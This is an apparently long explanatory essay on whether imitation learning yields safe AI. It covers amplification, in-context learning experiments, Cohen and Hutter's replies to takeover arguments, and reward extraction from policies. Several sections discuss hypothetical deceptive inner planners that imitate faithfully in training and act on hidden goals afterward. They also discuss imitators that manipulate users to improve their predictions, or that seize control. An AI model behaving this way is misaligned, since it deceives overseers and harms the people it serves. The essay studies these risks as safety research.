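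Christiano replied that he had never claimed that trustworthy parts guarantee a trustworthy whole. He thought harmful goals come from particular kinds of optimization, so he hoped to start with weak agents that don't do those kinds, combine them in ways that don't introduce them, and repeat. He conceded that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for an arbitrarily long time, but expected that even people with only a short time each would eventually reach good enough answers. He thought the remaining disagreement was about whether mental work can be split into pieces, and that experiments could help settle it. The 2018 experiments couldn't help settle it because they used problems chosen to split neatly.

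A commenter described a thought experiment they had discussed with Christiano, in which humans try their hardest to be helpful, harmless assistants to an alien civilization. The humans would misunderstand many details of alien life, but they could probably learn what would count as a catastrophe for the aliens and avoid it. If that is right, an imitation can be quite inaccurate about Alice and still be safe, as long as its mistakes are the ordinary kind.

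### A copy of someone who learns

The members of Yudkowsky's imagined bureaucracy never get past algebra because none of them has more than a day to learn. Steven Byrnes argued in 2026 that all imitators have a similar limitation. A person who spends years in a new career develops new concepts. Byrnes thinks that imitation can capture a person before and after a month of studying some branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between.

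In Byrnes's main example, a program learns to play the video game Breakout by trial and error, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine a network's behaviour) over a million steps. Developers train a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict every move the program makes during those steps. They then stop updating the transformer's weights and let it play on. Byrnes asks whether it would keep improving for another ten million moves, as the original program could, until it used strategies that appear nowhere in its training data.

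An ideal Bayesian imitator that considered every possible program would keep improving, because those programs include the learning program it is imitating. Byrnes expects that a trained transformer would not, because its weights no longer change. It would have to reproduce, in the temporary activity of a fixed network, what the original learner achieved by changing its own weights millions of times. He argues that the only practical way to find out where a large learning process leads is to run it, which is no longer imitation learning.

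Byrnes doesn't expect a longer memory or a notebook to help either. He imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it several textbooks on the subject to consult. He predicts that it couldn't go beyond the books, though nobody has run the experiment. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and each time the model produces a word, it has to make sense of all the unfamiliar concepts from scratch in a fixed number of processing steps. A human student changes while reading, so a sentence that meant nothing in the first week is clear in the fourth.

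Several commenters replied that the model's own notes could substitute for new weights. After working out what a matrix is, the model could write an explanation suited to itself, which it might then need only a few processing steps to understand and build on. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook material, which the model would also read as if for the first time. Another commenter attributed the limit to the transformer rather than to imitation. Each time a transformer with D layers processes its input, it can carry out at most a number of learning steps proportional to D, whereas a network that passes a large internal state from one moment to the next has no such limit. Another reader trained a small network of that kind to imitate 50 steps of a standard learning rule and found that it kept learning until step 100.

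The argument applies only partly to imitative amplification, because training puts whatever Alice and the model work out in one round into the model's weights before the next. But each round includes only what she can work out in ten minutes with the model's answers, so a concept that takes her a month to acquire never appears in the training data unless a series of ten-minute steps leads to it. Byrnes also doubts that a closed group of language models can invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. When a commenter cited a new system that seemed to do this in mathematics, Byrnes pointed out that it relied on a proof checker to tell good results from bad ones. An imitator of Alice has no comparable way to check results for most of what she cares about.

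The successes of today's language models neither confirm nor refute Byrnes's claim, which concerns imitation alone, because developers also train these models by reinforcement learning.

### Training on whole learning histories

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already tried to imitate a learner in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They recorded reinforcement learning programs on thousands of separate tasks, from their first attempts until they were skilled. They then trained a transformer by behavioural cloning to predict each action from the earlier observations, actions and rewards over several attempts at the task. Since the programs improve from one attempt to the next, the transformer can predict their actions well only if it predicts the improvement.

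In one task, an agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal in a dark room of 9 by 9 squares. In another, it has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks, fewer than 2,000 of which occurred in training. A third is a three-dimensional maze that the agent sees only as images. A transformer trained on learning histories got better at new tasks from one attempt to the next, with its weights fixed, while a transformer trained only on expert play mostly did not. When Laskin and colleagues started both with a record of mediocre play in the dark room, the first improved until it was nearly perfect, and the second stayed at about the level of that record.

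The transformer also needed fewer attempts to learn than the programs it imitated. A network can do this by learning to skip a slow learner's detours. In one test, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth attempt from the recordings, and the transformer improved correspondingly faster.

A critic soon objected that in tasks this simple, a single successful attempt reveals everything there is to learn. In the dark room, the agent only needs to discover which of 81 squares holds the goal, which is about 6.3 bits of information. In the task with the key and the door, it needs about 12.7 bits. A network can do well by exploring until it finds a reward and then returning to the same place, which is much less than learning how to learn.

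Byrnes similarly complains that this line of research doesn't distinguish between learning a skill from the teacher and learning the teacher's way of acquiring skills. Someone who watches a friend take an hour to beat a difficult opponent in a video game, and then wins in five minutes, has learned the trick but not how to discover tricks. He proposes testing this by cutting off the recordings while the teacher is still improving and checking whether the imitator goes on to surpass everything it has seen. The published procedure can't provide this evidence because Laskin and colleagues ran each program until it had mastered its task before saving the record. The original programs also ended up slightly better than the transformer.

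One of their results is harder to dismiss. In a game with ten levers, the better rewards were under odd-numbered levers 95% of the time during training, and under even-numbered levers 95% of the time in the test. The transformer still did nearly as well as the rule it had imitated, so it hadn't just memorized where rewards tend to be. But this rule needs only a count and an average for each lever, which a network can recompute from the record at every step. The experiments therefore show that a fixed network can imitate a learner whose knowledge fits into a few numbers, which is much less than a person knows after learning a profession.

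*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a field of agents that solve new tasks without changing their weights. Some of the later methods do not imitate a learner. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues train a transformer to predict the best action directly, which requires training tasks whose best actions are already known. One of Byrnes's readers cited a later system whose imitator appeared on a graph to outperform its teacher, but withdrew the example after Byrnes suggested that the graph left out later training in which the teacher kept improving. The same reader mentioned OmniRL, which was trained on many randomly generated decision problems. It learns unfamiliar tasks as it attempts them, but does no better than decent agents trained separately for each task.

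### Can an imitator learn as a person learns?

The disagreement matters for safety because a plan may depend on the imitator doing nothing but imitate. One such plan is *adversarially robust augmentation and distillation*, which Cole Wyeth developed with Abram Demski and proposed in 2025. A human consults a slightly more intelligent advisor under strict rules about which advice to accept, such as requiring proofs that a computer can check. An imitator then learns to act as the human and advisor did together, takes the human's place, and consults a slightly better advisor. The extra ability comes from advisors that developers train by other means and don't trust, rather than from copies of the model as in imitative amplification, so the plan relies on the imitator to keep the human's values. Wyeth cited Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is probably safe.

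Byrnes objected that the first imitation step would lose more ability than the advisor had added, because the human can learn new things over weeks and the imitator can't. Wyeth replied that humans learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a human would learn too.

To make the disagreement precise, Byrnes proposed a case from chess in which AlphaZero is trained to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and a transformer is then trained on the full history of how it got there. He asked whether the transformer, with its weights fixed, could continue the improvement to 3500, far beyond any human. Wyeth at first said it certainly could not. When Byrnes explained that he meant to include future imitation methods, Wyeth said it would work, perhaps with access to a chess simulator and about as many practice games as AlphaZero would need.

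The writer Gwern Branwen described how a language model might do something similar for Go. A position and the model's estimates of its possible moves take up a few hundred tokens, so about 200 positions fit into a memory of 200,000 tokens. The model could write out the positions that follow from the 14 most promising moves, use them to correct its first estimates, and update its weights to predict the corrected ones. Byrnes did not particularly object to this, but argued that such a system is no longer a pure imitator because it changes its weights to play better.

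He illustrated the danger with Pac-Man. Suppose an agent learns by imitating people who are always kind to the ghosts, and then continues to learn by reinforcement, with the game's score as its reward. It will soon stop being kind to the ghosts. An argument that imitation is safe applies only to the first stage, so adding a second way of learning restores the agent's ability to learn but loses the safety argument.

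Wyeth answered that imitation could remain the only objective. The developers would define a large family of learning procedures that includes human learning, then use recordings of a person to find the one that learns as that person does. Once running, the imitator would change its own weights, but only through the learning procedure it had copied from the person. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle. But he noted elsewhere that even ambitious searches for learning procedures have explored spaces of only about 100 bits, far less than the code of a complete learning algorithm.

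He also asked why anyone would need the rest of the plan if such an imitator existed, since its makers could run a million copies of one trusted researcher at a hundred times human speed and have them work on AI safety. Wyeth thought this would be powerful but costly compared with other ways of building capable systems, and doubted that the copies would stay faithful for long. At that speed, a copy would live through a thousand years in a decade, and since no human has lived that long, it isn't clear what a faithful copy should do by then.

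## The dispute over whether copying a planner produces a dangerous planner

A copy of Alice that stays accurate for years has to handle trips she never took, so something inside it must perform the same function as her planning. Both camps mostly accept this, but they disagree about whether that planning would stay as limited as hers and whether it could come to serve aims that aren't hers.

### From imitating a planner to containing one

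The machine learning researcher David Krueger set out the worry in three steps in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). A flexible model that favours simple explanations and learns to imitate human decisions should closely approximate the process behind them, which includes planning. The approximation won't be exact, so training might produce a system that plans for something its makers don't want. Such a system would probably have *instrumental goals*, such as getting money or staying switched on, which help with almost any other aim and would make the system dangerous.

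The expectation that a model will find the planning process rests on an intuition about simplicity. A list of Alice's bookings gets longer with every trip, whereas a short planning procedure and a description of her tastes could account for all of them. Hardly anyone disputes that the copy will be inexact, so the argument depends on which errors it contains. In Krueger's example, the copy lacks a limit. Alice plans a few months ahead and stops looking once she has found a decent trip. A learner might infer the same planning without the time horizon, or without the threshold for a good enough trip. It could then plan to spend ten years gaining control of a railway to get better connections.

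Krueger noted that the same concern applies to any demonstrator, human or not, whose decisions look like long-range planning. He also listed three objections to his own argument. People may act on information that the learner lacks, in which case the best-fitting model may look nothing like a planner. The errors may be harmless. Designers could choose a type of model that cannot plan, although it would presumably imitate planners badly in new situations. He said he was very unsure how much the problem mattered.

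In a later online exchange, he specified that he was worried about superhuman planning, because he thought most reasonable measures of simplicity would favour it over human planning. For example, "do whatever best achieves the goal" is a shorter instruction than a full description of how a tired person with habits and a budget chooses a train.

### What the recordings can rule out

A critic in that exchange answered with the example of an ideal Bayesian predictor. For every possible goal, the predictor starts with a hypothesis that the human pursues this goal with superhuman planning. A planner like that would take over the world or do something equally drastic. The recordings show no such behavior, so the predictor drops all these hypotheses almost at once. Hypotheses of human-like planning towards a slightly wrong goal might last longer, but the critic didn't see how hypotheses of dangerously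 powerful planning could.

The strength of this reply depends on how often the two kinds of planner would choose differently. Suppose the record has 10,000 of Alice's decisions, and a limited and an unlimited planner make the same predictions for all but 100. In those 100 cases, the limited planner gives her actual choice a probability of 0.9 and the unlimited one gives it 0.01. Each case favours the limited planner by a factor of 90, or 6.5 bits, and together they favour it by

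100 · log₂(0.9/0.01) ≈ 649 bits

If the unlimited planner were simpler by 50 bits, eight such decisions would cancel its advantage. If it gave her choices a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.01, all 100 decisions would yield only 17 bits of evidence against it, and it would remain the more probable hypothesis. If both hypotheses gave each of her choices the same probability, the data would not change the odds.

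Ordinary records probably contain many decisions that distinguish Alice from a planner without limits. In Alice's job and on her salary, such a planner couldn't take over anything, but it would have little reason to pay for a window seat or spend an idle week at the beach when the money and time could serve its goal later. Alice's everyday choices can therefore show that she isn't that sort of planner, even if the records never show her turning down a chance at world domination.

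Cohen and Hutter make this reply to what they call the Simplicity of Optimality Argument. In that argument, the learner infers that the simplest description of some recorded actions is that they achieve a goal X optimally. It then pursues X optimally in similar contexts, which typically involves taking control of humanity. Cohen and Hutter object that a predictor has to fit the whole record, and that a model in which the demonstrator acts like a human in most contexts and like a perfect optimizer in a few special ones is more complicated than a model in which the demonstrator always acts like a human. People also couldn't assemble a record of only optimal actions, because they can't recognize them. Even very thorough human work, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like seizing control of the world to guarantee the result.

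They add that the argument relies on two different ideas of competence. The human record looks optimal only if competence means ordinary, sensible, high-quality work, but the imitator is dangerous only if competence means total control.

This restatement differs from Krueger's post, which doesn't mention optimal actions or special contexts. The post is about an inexact copy, and the claim about simplicity comes from his later comment. Cohen and Hutter answer that claim well, but they have a weaker answer to another of his points. Krueger called the critic's argument very good and said he was still deciding how decisive it was. He imagined a neural network learning through sudden insights that it refines afterwards. It might first learn to plan, and only later learn to plan within certain limits and with certain habits. The period between the two could be dangerous.

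The figures above show how this could happen. For a Bayesian predictor, 649 bits are decisive. For a network in training, they are a difference of 0.045 nats in the average loss per decision, and training may spend a long time on larger improvements first. Cohen and Hutter consider a related idea, that a learner might settle on an explanation close to the right one, and reply that an advanced algorithm will make any small edit that improves the fit. That reply addresses the end result of training but not Krueger's concern, which is what happens before then. However, a half-trained network that only predicts old bookings does no harm unless its developers use it too early or it can influence the rest of its training.

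### Does the copy inherit a planner's drives?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, once gave imitation learning as an example of how to build an agent that acts in the world without being goal-directed. Wei Dai objected that if the person being imitated is goal-directed, an imitator can work out what that person would do in a new situation only by performing the same sort of computation as a goal-directed agent. An imitator that can't cope with new situations is closer to a tool than to an agent.

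Shah answered that an imitator of humans would be only as goal-directed as humans are, and so less goal-directed than the agents in most stories about AI takeover. He also considered an assistant that pursues X because he does, and switches to Y when he switches. He would describe its goal as whatever his own goal is. He expected it to lack some of the usual instrumental goals, whereas an agent that wanted X for itself would have a reason to prevent the switch.

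Another participant asked what would make the assistant switch. A network with fixed weights, trained while Shah pursued X, would probably continue with X unless it had also learned how he changes his mind. Shah said he had been thinking of a system that keeps learning from the person. Such a system can also be uncertain about what the person would do and look for more evidence before acting. If it found a new kind of resource, it would take the resource only if it was confident that the person would. Shah conceded that the imitation methods of the time did not guarantee this. An imitator trained with them might take the resource, leave it alone or burn it so that nobody could have it.

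Dai's claim about computation and Shah's claim about motives can both be true, because an imitator may have to reason about means and ends as Alice does and still have no motive to keep its present goals. Shah's reply is weaker for an imitator that developers train once and then leave alone.

Imitation also doesn't remove the drives Alice already has. She earns money, buys insurance and stays out of danger, and a good imitator will predict that she does. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call it plausible that a system which learns to imitate what people write will also imitate human drives, including self-preservation. The recordings show Alice protecting herself, which leaves open whether a machine acting in her place should protect her or itself.

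### Four things an imitator could contain

An imitator could produce Alice's choices in at least four ways. The table compares them in two situations that the recordings don't cover, and shows whether each could imitate her perfectly in every situation.

| What the imitator contains | Her usual train line closes | She loses interest in the trip | Could it match her everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
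| Stored responses | Repeats the answer from a similar case | Repeats the answer from a similar case | Only with an entry for every situation |
| A model of her planning, which it consults | Does what it predicts she would choose | Predicts that she would cancel, and cancels | Yes |
| A planner with her goals as its own | Looks for another way to get her there | May keep trying to get her there | Only if it plans no better than she does and changes its goals when she does |
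| A planner with other goals that acts like her | Acts like her while that serves its goals | Acts like her while that serves its goals | Only if it never acts on its other goals |

All four kinds of imitator can match the recorded decisions perfectly, so a low loss doesn't rule any of them out. Matching Alice in every situation is much harder. An imitator that did so could not, in practice, rely on stored responses, because a choice that depends on 40 yes-or-no circumstances would need about a trillion entries. Nor could it be a planner that ever acts on goals she doesn't share. It could still either consult a model of her planning or plan with her goals as its own.

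Cole Wyeth, whose plan for augmenting humans with AI advisors relies on faithful imitation, regards this as good news. According to his *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, an aligned AI must both represent a person's values and care about them, and getting it to care is surprisingly hard. An imitator needs only to represent the values, because an accurate model of a person pursues that person's values as they would whenever it runs. Wyeth adds that the model must stay accurate in new circumstances and over long periods, and that its agency must come from the person it imitates, not from an inner planner that arose in training.

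On this view, an imitator that consults a model of Alice is about as goal-directed as Alice once it acts on the model's answers. Its processing is value-laden, because changing the goal that the model attributes to her would change what the system does. It would differ from a planner that has Alice's goals as its own in how it improved as it became more capable. A commenter on the exchange between Dai and Shah observed that a more capable human gets better at achieving personal aims, whereas a more capable imitator should only get better at imitating the same human. With more computing power, a planner with Alice's goals would find itineraries she could never have found, while a system that consults a model of her would predict more precisely which mediocre itinerary she would settle for. Of these two improvements, only the more precise prediction lowers the imitation loss.

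### For lack of will or lack of power

Cohen and Hutter begin their case by observing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be easy to distinguish from a human on both counts. Since training pushes the imitator towards behaviour that nobody can distinguish from a human's, they think anyone who predicts such an outcome should carefully defend every step of the argument.

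They then answer six arguments from other writers. Because they restate each argument in their own words, some of their versions go further than the originals. The final paper appeared in the journal *AI Magazine* in November 2025.

Vasco Grilo had posted a draft of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024. A commenter named Matthew accepted Cohen and Hutter's conclusion but thought their opening argument was weak. He argued that no human has ever controlled all of humanity because none could, so history contains no data on what people would do with such power. Grilo replied that few people want that much, and that someone who received 10 million dollars would rather invest it than take great risks to turn it into 10 trillion. Matthew answered that he would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take the 10 trillion without other people's consent, given the chance.

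Matthew is right that we cannot separate will from ability using the historical record, which weakens the claim about control. The claim about extinction holds up better because, as Grilo pointed out, many people seek power to win praise from others, and extinction would leave nobody to praise them. An imitator of people might therefore rule badly without wanting everyone dead, and Cohen and Hutter set out to argue only against the risk of extinction.

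Matthew instead expected imitators to be safe because imitation wouldn't give them extraordinary powers. He added that relying on a system's weakness is a poor long-term strategy. Imitators also might not be weak. Developers could run a million fast copies of an accurate imitator of one researcher, and a model that imitates millions of writers can combine knowledge that no single person has. The recordings only show how people act with human abilities, so an imitator with far greater abilities would have to guess how people would act if they had them.

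### A plan and its execution

In January 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that a system able to simulate a human doing mathematics or means-end reasoning must have the ability to do those things somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter call this the Rational Subroutine Argument. They add a second step that is not in Yudkowsky's message, in which the reasoning subroutine finds that it can best achieve its ends by gaining control over humans, and does so.

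Cohen and Hutter first object that the simulation needs only human-like reasoning, which is fairly good but somewhat lazy. Predicting human behaviour does not seem to require a planner that would use every available resource in the universe.

Their more basic objection is that a planning subroutine must be given a goal, a set of available actions and an account of what those actions do. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers, the actions are keystrokes, and the account describes how keystrokes send emails and move money. The subroutine will return a list of keystrokes, but no computers will be made unless something types the keystrokes. The output itself only changes some values in a computer's memory. A subroutine could in principle plan over those values directly, and its plan would then take effect as soon as it finished. But a human reasons about emails and bank accounts, so simulating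 that reasoning never involves giving the subroutine memory values as its actions.

However, an assistant that acts in Alice's place does type the keystrokes. If it simulates her planning and the result is "book the 9:15", it books the 9:15. The simulated plan therefore affects the world, but it is a plan for Alice's goals, made with her options and roughly her level of skill. Cohen and Hutter's reply works as long as those inputs are right. It doesn't cover an imitator that has misjudged her goals, as Krueger's inexact copy might, or one whose developers later reuse its planning ability for something else.

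The writer Gwern Branwen described in a 2022 story how the wrong inputs might arrive. In Cohen and Hutter's restatement, which they call the Character Destiny Argument, a model that imitates human text concludes that its recent outputs belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It then continues the story as it expects it to go, with the AI taking over. Branwen considered this plausible enough to discuss but not likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model has no reason to expect such a story unless someone prompts it with one, and that even then it would be imitating a human author. A human author can write that a character outwits every government on Earth, but the author doesn't know how to do it, so the text would contain no working plan. The reply assumes that the model writes only as well as its human authors could.

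### A planner that waits for its chance

If a planner with other goals makes exactly the choices Alice would make until training ends, the recorded decisions can't be used to distinguish it from an honest imitator. Two of the six arguments are about how such a planner might arise.

Cohen and Hutter trace the Cartesian Demon Argument to an essay Christiano published in 2016. In their restatement, a good predictor must give weight to many possible worlds, some of which contain intelligent beings who suspect that a predictor might be simulating them. These beings broadcast an imitation of human behaviour so that their world fits the predictor's data, then later insert a well-timed false output to influence our world. Christiano thought this might happen with advanced AI but did not call it likely.

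Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to choose our world at random from a range of important worlds they could exploit. A predictor can explain its data more simply by supposing that the data come from a random world in that range and leaving out the beings. Specifying where in the world the data come from takes the same number of bits either way. Cohen and Hutter add that if the explanation with the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives. The beings are one possible source of the treacherous models that Cohen and Christiano debated in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*.

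The Deceptive Alignment Argument, which is about neural networks, comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues. In Cohen and Hutter's version for imitators, training produces a network with an inner planner that has its own goal. The planner believes that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training determine how training changes its weights, and that its outputs after training will affect the world. It therefore imitates the human perfectly during training, so that its goal stays intact, and acts on that goal afterward.

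Cohen and Hutter say that the 2019 paper doesn't make this argument about imitators, that its examples involve reinforcement learning agents, and that it claims only that deception might happen. They direct their criticism at people who cite the paper as evidence about imitators. Hubinger has maintained that the paper's reasoning applies to any kind of machine learning, so the argument about imitators still needs an answer. Cohen and Hutter offer two answers.

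The first concerns the planner's beliefs. Training favours an inner planner only to the extent that it helps predict the human. Nothing that happens after the next weight update makes the planner more useful, and it has never observed its outputs affecting anything outside the network. It does not need to believe that its surroundings will still exist after the current prediction, or that it is a particular program on Earth. Existing planning algorithms work well without representing what they are. A planner with these beliefs is more complicated, so training is less likely to find it.

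This reply is plausible for an imitator of Alice's bookings, but less secure for a model that learns from text about how developers train and deploy AI. Such a model has to know these facts to predict the text, although it needn't apply them to itself. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that recent AI systems can sometimes detect when someone is evaluating them. Most of these systems have also gone through reinforcement learning, so the evidence doesn't show that imitation alone produces this kind of self-knowledge.

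Cohen and Hutter also answer that the planner could not protect itself from changes made by training. A deceptive network needs a part that predicts what the human would do, since it has to give that answer during training. The planner only approves the answer each time, which a fixed rule could do equally well. Training therefore does nothing to preserve the planner's machinery, and changes to the weights will tend to degrade it or turn it to something useful, such as spotting exceptions. The planner can't steer these changes, because doing anything other than approving the answer would expose it.

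Cohen and Hutter expect the planner to decay even if it uses the same weights as the imitation. They compare it to a network that has learned to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If its developers continue training it only on pictures, it will gradually lose its ability to identify recording artists.

They concede that this is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on how developers build the network. One weakness is that the decay may be slow. Suppose the planner's approval passes through a common kind of switch whose output runs from 0 to 1 and flattens out towards both ends. When the output is 0.99995, a change in the input has about 5,000 times less effect than when it is 0.5, and the training pressure on the weights behind the switch shrinks accordingly. Many training methods also shrink weights that contribute nothing to the output, which would speed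 up the decay, but training might still end before the decay is complete.

The comparison with pictures and recordings also fits an imitator of a planner less well than it seems to, because planning helps to predict what Alice will do, whereas recognizing artists doesn't help with pictures. Training would therefore keep most of the machinery that a deceptive planner needs, and only the foreign goal and the control over the output would be superfluous. Yudkowsky's modest claim about ability implies a smaller step from an honest imitator to a deceptive one. By Cohen and Hutter's argument, training would still favour the honest version, but perhaps not by much.

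### Predictors with aims of their own

An imitator might also become dangerous if it developed its own goal of making accurate predictions. Cohen and Hutter trace the Attention Director Argument to Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). In their version, predicting well requires choosing what to think about, and something inside the predictor makes these choices with accuracy as its goal. Most goals are easier to reach with control over humanity and all its resources, so this inner process tries to gain that control.

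Yudkowsky's essay is about an "oracle", a machine that answers questions, and doesn't discuss human imitators. Yudkowsky argues that an oracle needs goals to decide how to think, what information to acquire and how to improve its own code, and that a powerful optimizer without human values is frightening even if its only goal is to answer questions. This concern applies only partly to imitators, since an imitator with fixed weights doesn't need to rewrite its own code.

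Cohen and Hutter answer that the inner process will never try to influence anything outside the computation it is part of, because it will believe that its choices affect only the rest of that computation. It could instead believe that its choices can also affect the Earth, for example through electrical disturbances in the computer. Both beliefs fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that calculations have no such side effects. The process will adopt the first belief, they argue, because it is simpler.

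Cohen and Hutter argue that the predictor needs more than its detailed model of the Earth to take the wide view, even though that model includes the computer it runs on. The model describes what the computer in fact does. To choose between actions, the process also needs to know what would happen if the computer did something else, which requires an additional rule for how each possible choice would alter the machine.

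The answer assumes that the predictor's outputs have never affected anything it later has to predict. This isn't true of an assistant that books Alice's trips if its developers keep training it on what she does next. Suppose she takes the train 60% of the time and flies otherwise. The best possible average loss is then 0.67 nats. If the assistant nudged her into taking the train 99% of the time, the best possible loss would drop to 0.06, so steering her would improve the score far more than understanding her better. A commenter in another discussion imagined a more extreme version, in which an imitator that can act in the world imitates people less accurately for a while in order to install surveillance of them.

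Krueger wrote that many people find supervised learning reassuring because nothing in it rewards a system for influencing the world. He thought this was partly right, but that such systems might still behave as if they sought influence, depending on the task and on how developers choose between models.

Bengio and colleagues propose training rules that are meant to prevent this. They distinguish predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions to bring something about. Their predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and developers may not reward or select a version of it based on what happened after they deployed it. This rules out even choosing between two versions by how accurate each was once people had seen its predictions. Later observations can enter the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records. Nudging Alice towards the train therefore can't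 improve the predictor's score in its current training run, because the bookings it is scored on are already in the data.

The proposal also departs from imitation. An imitator of text learns to write "the night bus is comfortable" because people write it. Bengio and colleagues would instead record that a certain person wrote this on a certain date, and have the predictor estimate separately whether the night bus is comfortable. They hope the predictor will treat human goals and deceptions as facts to explain, without adopting them. Cohen is an author of both this paper and the defence of imitation. The two papers are compatible, since an imitator could pick up human drives that nobody wants in a machine and still be very unlikely to cause extinction.

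An inner planner could still arise by accident, and for this case Bengio and colleagues prove a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

Bengio and colleagues imagine sorting randomly initialized predictors into groups with about the same loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply such a share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a billion. They expect R to be tiny because a predictor has to make many coordinated errors to cause serious harm, such as repeatedly underestimating the danger of steps in the same plan. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harmful consequences.

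These are arguments about the size of C and R, not measurements. Krueger's worry can be read as being about C. If planning is useful for prediction, training will favour networks that plan, and dangerous networks may be more common among these than among random networks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a planner could still be hidden in the network's weights, but they expect its errors to show up in the loss or in the predictor's explanations.

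The guarantee covers only the predictor. A short program could repeatedly query the predictor for Alice's most likely next action and carry it out. The result is again a copycat, which pursues Alice's goals through her simulated planning even though the predictor has no goals. Bengio and colleagues propose using the predictor to estimate the harm from each action first and blocking any action whose estimated harm exceeds a limit, which requires somebody to decide what counts as harm.

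## Reading a reward function out of a copied policy

An imitator's training objective contains no reward function, but anyone with the finished policy can calculate one from it. The method comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, the study of how to infer a reward function from behaviour.

### From probabilities to rewards

The calculation assumes that the agent chooses better actions more often, according to a particular rule. Let Q(s, a) be the long-run value of taking action a in situation s, including the immediate reward and everything that follows. The agent then chooses a with probability

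π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)), summed over all available actions b

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive this rule for an agent that maximizes its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the same for every action, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

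Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = log( π(a | s) / π(b | s) )

If Alice takes the train 90% of the time and flies 10% of the time, the train is worth about 2.2 units (ln 9) more to her than the flight. At 99% and 1%, the gap would be 4.6. The size of the bonus for variety, here 1, sets the unit, so these numbers are meaningful only relative to each other.

Q combines the immediate reward r with the value of what comes later. If s′ is the next situation and the discount factor γ is how much a reward counts when it arrives one step later, then Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]. Rearranging gives the reward:

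r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)]

To use this formula, we need to know where each action leads, the discount factor and V. The policy doesn't determine V. Cao and colleagues prove that for any values of V, there is exactly one reward function for which the policy is optimal once the bonus is counted. With n situations and k actions in each, a reward function has n · k numbers. The policy fixes n · (k − 1) of them, leaving one free number per situation.

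Suppose Alice's train arrives in the city centre, her flight lands at a remote airport, and γ is 0.9. If V is zero everywhere, the train has a reward of −0.1 and the flight −2.3, as if she disliked flying. If V is 2.44 units higher in the centre than at the airport, the two journeys have equal rewards, as if she cared only about where she ended up. Both reward functions fit her past choices perfectly. But if the airline starts landing in the centre, the first predicts that she will still take the train 90% of the time, and the second predicts 50%.

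Watching her after the change would show which reward she is acting on. Cao and colleagues prove that a reward can be determined up to a constant by observing how an agent acts on it under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. A record of one person's ordinary trips may not vary enough for this.

### Improving a clone with its own reward

Engineers extract rewards mainly to deal with accumulating errors, because a learner with a reward function can practise in situations that the recordings don't cover. Adversarial imitation, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a classifier to distinguish the learner from the demonstrator and rewards the learner for behaviour that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator. The classifier and the learner adapt to each other, which can make training unstable. Inverse soft Q-learning, which Divyansh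 Garg and colleagues published in 2021, learns a single Q function and derives both the policy and the reward from it.

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, start from an ordinary clone:

1. They clone the demonstrator, keeping the policy q close to a uniform policy p wherever the recordings give no guidance.
2. They give each action a reward of α · log(q/p), where α sets the scale. The clone is already optimal for this reward, which is what "coherent" refers to.
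3. They improve the clone by reinforcement learning on this reward, with a smaller bonus for variety. With the original bonus there would be nothing to improve.

If Alice has only two options and α is 1, taking the train earns log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and taking the flight earns log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. Choosing each as often as she does earns 0.37 on average. In a situation unlike any in the recordings, q equals p and every action earns zero, so the learner earns more by returning to familiar situations.

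Watson and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world with one goal and one forbidden state, adding random gusts of wind absent in training. The expert scored 0.052, the new method 0.044, adversarial imitation 0.043, and both the clone and inverse soft Q-learning 0.002. On harder control tasks, the new method could succeed with a single demonstration when the clone could not. But if a clone trained on many demonstrations still failed, the new method seemed to fail too.

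The extracted reward needed several corrections. Ordinary networks don't fall back on a uniform policy in unfamiliar situations, so Watson and colleagues designed one that roughly does. They also found it useful to keep adjusting the reward during training, so that the learner couldn't exploit its remaining errors. In robot tasks that end on success, the reward was typically positive at every step, which encourages a learner to prolong the task instead of finishing it. This incentive came from the extraction, and nothing suggests that the people who demonstrated the tasks shared it. Watson and colleagues fixed the problem by shifting the rewards below zero.

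### The reward inside a language model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, apply the same algebra to language models. A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, then turns the logits into probabilities with the exponential rule above. The logits can therefore serve as Q. Li and colleagues prove that the logits of a model trained on next-token prediction solve a version of the inverse soft Q-learning problem. The next situation is always the text so far plus the chosen token, so without discounting the V terms cancel from one token to the next. Up to a scale factor, the reward for a whole answer is

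r(answer) = log π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt)

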